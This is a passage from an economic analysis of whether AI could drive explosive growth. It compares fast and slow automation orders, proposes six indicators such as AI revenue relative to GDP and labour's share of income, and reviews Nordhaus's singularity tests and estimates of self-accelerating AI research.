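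Suppliers can change in the same way. In the earlier demand model, a developer's compute growth settled at 50 per cent a year when chips got 20 per cent cheaper each year. If chip makers and builders bought AI labour from the developer and used it to cut costs by 30 per cent a year, the developer's supplies would get cheaper faster and its compute growth would settle at 70 per cent.

AI revenue also becomes large enough to affect buyers' incomes. Let w be AI's share of the economy's output. One per cent more AI services adds about w per cent to output, because an input adds to output roughly in proportion to what it earns. Richer buyers then bid up the price of AI by w/ε per cent. If we add this to the direct effect of selling more, the percentage rise in the AI industry's revenue from 1 per cent more compute is

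φ = 1 − 1/ε + w/ε = 1 − (1 − w)/ε

| AI's share of output (w) | φ when ε = 2 | φ when ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The top row is the firm loop with outside buyers, and the bottom row is the fully automated economy, Y = A·K. The exponent rises steadily between them, with no threshold at which one loop replaces the other. The illustration keeps AI models equally capable, so φ never exceeds one, and any acceleration would have to come from better technology. The illustration also assumes that AI can replace other inputs fairly easily. If ε were below one, AI's share of output would shrink as AI became more plentiful, and the economy would never reach the lower rows.

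Companies may also be slow to use AI that is already good enough. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between when AI can match human researchers at the same cost and when it replaces them, because regulation and slow adoption could keep people in the job for years.

### The fast order and the slow order

Researchers disagree about which work AI will take over first. 80,000 Hours describes a "faster" camp, mostly people trained in mathematics, physics and computer science, and a "slower" camp, mostly economists.

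In the fast order, AI automates AI research first. Perhaps 10 million AI researchers work on software in data centres while daily life changes little. If they make three years of progress in one, the same chips can run about 270 million of them a year later, each more capable than before. Developers then use them for chip production, robots and science, and finally for the rest of the economy. The research burst lasts 3 to 12 months, and industrial growth speeds up afterwards.

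The physical part would still take time. Todd estimates that if companies converted the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, the factories could produce between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year. The conversion would take human work at first.

In the slow order, AI research never sets off its own burst. Chips, robots and general work advance together over 5 to 20 years, and revenue from each pays for more of the others. Todd's example is GATE. With its standard settings, world output doubles within five years of AI becoming able to do a tenth of economically important tasks. After 15 years, output is 30 times larger and growing by 50 per cent a year. Those results depend on the investment boom discussed earlier, which has not happened.

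Todd thinks a mixture of the two is quite likely. In that scenario, progress slows after 2028 as compute becomes harder to expand, but AI stays useful enough to attract investment. In the 2030s, researchers overcome the last obstacles to automating their own work, and the fast order begins in a world that already has more robots.

Industry could also take off without a burst of progress in software. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Whichever comes first, data centres need sites, and local opposition has already stopped some projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

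In the slow order, AI revenue, investment and the division of income between workers and owners would shift over several years. In the fast order, they might hardly change until AI research had already accelerated. Little change in the national accounts is therefore good evidence that the slow order has not gone far, but poor evidence about the fast one.

### Six indicators

The signal values below are rough. Some follow from the earlier models and others are a matter of judgment.

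| Indicator | What it measures | Value that would signal the change | Latest reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sales to automated activities | Share of AI revenue from buyers whose own production needs hardly any people | More than half, and rising | Indirect only: 5.7% of work hours involved generative AI in mid-2025, mostly for separate tasks | A developer knows who pays, but not always whether a person uses the result |
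| AI revenue relative to GDP | Size of AI sales next to the whole economy | 2% while still doubling every year; tens of per cent for a mostly economy-wide loop | About 0.4% of US output for OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Leaves out AI that other companies use internally; counts sales, not value added |
| Human work in making chips, data centres and robots | Wages along the whole supply chain, per dollar of product | Close to zero | Indirect only: Binder's tables of what industries buy from each other describe 2017 | An average can hide one task that no machine can do |
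| Labour's share of income | Wages and benefits as a share of output | Below about 20%, after a long fall | No fall since late 2022, after a correction for customs duties | May rise before it falls |
| Response of output to more machines | Extra output from 1% more machines | Close to 1%, against about a third of 1% today; then growth that speeds up as machines accumulate | No upward curve in output per dollar of new capital in 75 years of US data | May take more than a decade to show |
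| Machine saving against required investment | The breakaway surplus | Zero or more, year after year | No estimate, only worked examples | Official accounts do not separate the income of AI labour |

### Reading the indicators

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI's share of work hours was 4.1 per cent in late 2024, and that only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used the technology every day. Work hours are a poor guide to automated buyers, however, because they leave out the activities that matter most, which are those AI has taken over completely and nobody works on any more.

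A few companies may already be further along. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Fortune (2026), found "a small cohort of power users" giving AI agents whole chains of work, which the agents finish in hours instead of weeks. These companies are the closest so far to the automated insurer, though even they sell mostly to people.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion at the end of October 2026. That is about 0.4 per cent of American output. It is a little over 0.1 per cent of world output, which is the fairer comparison because both companies sell worldwide. Even at 0.4 per cent, the exponent φ in the illustration is 0.502 instead of 0.5, so the AI industry's effect on its customers' incomes is still negligible.

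The signal is set at 2 per cent because an industry with that share of output that doubles in a year adds up to 2 percentage points to growth, which is about the American economy's usual growth rate. If the two developers' revenue kept growing at October's pace of 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 2 per cent of American output in under two years. Their true contribution to growth would be smaller, because part of their revenue pays for chips and cloud services already counted in other companies' output, and part replaces wages. But revenue also understates what AI is worth to its users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted far more money to give up AI chatbots than the developers earn from them.

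To measure human work in production, we have to count suppliers' wages as well as the manufacturer's own. Suppose a robot sells for $100,000. Its maker pays $30,000 in wages and spends $50,000 on parts, and the parts makers pay 40 per cent of their revenue in wages. Human work then accounts for at least half the price. If the robot maker automated its own factory completely, human work would still account for $20,000, plus the wages paid by the parts makers' own suppliers. The loop closes only when the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply the factory can also run without people.

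The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an official measure of labour's share of income, but recent tariffs distort it. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, points out that the bureau does not correct for customs duties, which have risen sharply. If workers earn 60, owners earn 40 and companies pay another 2 in duties, dividing wages by 102 instead of 100 makes labour's share seem to fall from 60 to 58.8 per cent, although the split between workers and owners has not changed. With the correction, Prakken finds no decline, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He allows that the data may hide effects in particular industries, or that the effects may take longer to appear.

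Labour's share could stay stable even during rapid automation. Todd expects the first stages to raise wages in jobs that AI can't yet do, including many manual ones, because those jobs become the bottleneck. In the earlier two-task example, physical work ended up earning nearly all the income. An early sign could therefore be a rise in labour's share, with a fall coming only later.

### Building boom or transformation?

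Output growth is the most obvious thing to watch, but it is easy to misread because building a data centre adds to GDP that year, whether or not its chips ever produce anything useful. The capital spending of the five largest buyers was 1.2 per cent of American output in 2025 and may reach 2.4 per cent in 2026. If they spent all of it at home, the increase would add up to 1.2 percentage points to growth. The real effect is smaller because much of the money goes on imported chips and projects abroad, but a construction boom can still be mistaken for the economy-wide loop for a year or two.

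Federal Reserve economists (2026) published a set of indicators in July for telling the two loops apart. They wrote that financial markets had responded strongly to AI news, while output and labour-market data showed "limited signs of broad-based transformation". They suggest watching whether that gap narrows.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, has risen in the United States, and economists disagree about why. Brynjolfsson calls it a revival and a "wake-up call". *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the rise to staffing changes. Many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and they have since let them go, which raises output per hour without any new technology. The industries where productivity has risen fit this account better. According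 to The Economist, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that underlying productivity gains are near zero once the effect of investment is excluded. Even so, in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, assumed in its baseline for the first time that AI would raise output per worker.

A cleaner test is whether new machines produce more per dollar than old ones. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026), a preprint, looks for this in American national accounts. Its model separates machines that become cheaper for a given amount of output from machines that become more capable per dollar. Electrification, automation, computers and the internet all brought the first kind of improvement, but the second has not appeared in 75 years of post-war data. If AI improved the productivity of new capital by 1 per cent a year,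 the growth rate would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital in the model. We might not see this until the late 2030s.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed the best-known set of tests. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, meant by a singularity a time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year because information technology replaces human work. His first calculations used data that mostly stopped between 2012 and 2014:

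| What the test looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace workers (an elasticity of substitution above one) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century or more from a singularity |
| The ratio of capital to output is rising ever faster | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
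| Industries outside information technology show fast growth that official figures for computers have missed | No |

In his numerical example, growth starts to speed up only when capital earns more than 80 per cent of income, which is why the indicator table puts labour's share at 20 per cent. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The century-long estimates extend past trends, so they would miss any sudden change, and the companies building data centres have increased their spending almost fivefold in four years. The capital-to-output ratio test can also mislead, because an economy in the middle of a take-off could fail it. The ratio rises while machines accumulate faster than people can use them. Once machines do all the work, it stops rising, because output in Y = A·K grows at the same rate as the stock of machines. If research also improves the machines, the ratio falls.

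Stanford Digital Economy Lab's later project, *Tracking the economic singularity*, applies fixed rules to Nordhaus's six indicators to rate how strongly each one points to a take-off, and tracks the results over time. Its July 2026 update reported no decisive evidence of a transformation. An earlier version warned that even positive readings on all six would be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but would not prove that it was coming. Using several indicators reduces the risk of being misled by one odd reading, but all six would miss a fast order that had not yet reached the wider economy.

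The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also expects interest rates to rise sharply during the transition, and they could rise before output does. By the saving formula from the last section, with v at 1 and impatience at 2 per cent, investors who expect their consumption to grow by 20 per cent a year would require an interest rate of 22 per cent. Todd writes that financial markets do not seem to be pricing in any rise in growth. Interest rates are an imperfect guide, though, because in Caballero's model the owners of capital accept lower returns as they get richer.

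### Is AI research close to accelerating itself?

For the fast order, the most useful figure is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated this in September 2026, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one unit higher than Opus 4.7.

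Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the r from earlier. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute. The gain in research per unit of capability must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. The condition would hold if Anthropic's researchers became 15 per cent more productive by moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

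In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units above that model, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent per unit. A gain of 15 per cent per unit would have made the engineers about nine times as productive.

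The gap between 9 and 15 looks comfortable, but both numbers are soft. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 units would be only about 4 per cent per unit. The 15 per cent threshold moves just as easily. The next table recalculates it with other growth rates:

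| Algorithmic efficiency multiplies each year by | Research effort multiplies each year by | Gain needed per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (their assumption) | 3 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% |
| 3 | 5 | 23% |

The paper lists published estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 for efficiency. At 10, the threshold falls below 9 per cent and the conclusion reverses. The fivefold growth in research effort is an invented figure, but effort may well be growing faster than threefold now that OpenAI uses far more of its research compute to run coding agents. In a note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The gain per unit also seems to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to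 GPT-2.

Even a reliable estimate would be weak evidence about the wider economy, because the calibration covers only AI systems that improve AI algorithms, with human labour and training compute held fixed. If the gain passed 15 per cent, narrow capabilities could accelerate for a time while GDP barely changed. A gain below 15 per cent would not rule out the economy-wide loop, because hardware research and automated production also count towards the total in Davidson and colleagues' formula. Cunningham and colleagues left those larger loops out of their estimate partly because they expect them to be slower.

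### What nobody measures yet

The largest gap in the research figures is the cost of running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on this, in total or as a share of research budgets. They ask for that figure, yearly research spending, and a price index for that spending, because chips get cheaper while salaries rise. They also found almost no evidence on the gain in research per unit of capability, so they had to rely on a survey. A controlled trial that gave some research teams a newer model and others an older one would measure this gain directly.

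Nobody has measured Edhan and Hellman's breakaway surplus either, and tests of what AI can do will never measure it. National accounts would need to record income from AI labour separately and show how much of it the owners save.

Other indicators need better links between existing data. To estimate AI sales to automated activities, developers could sort their revenue by whether a person or a program started each request, and ask their largest customers how many people still work on the products the AI goes into. Cunningham and colleagues suggest connecting records of which tasks companies give to AI with what those companies produce. Statistical offices could do the same for the few industries that matter most to the loop, such as chip plants, power equipment and robot factories, and publish the hours of human work per unit produced.
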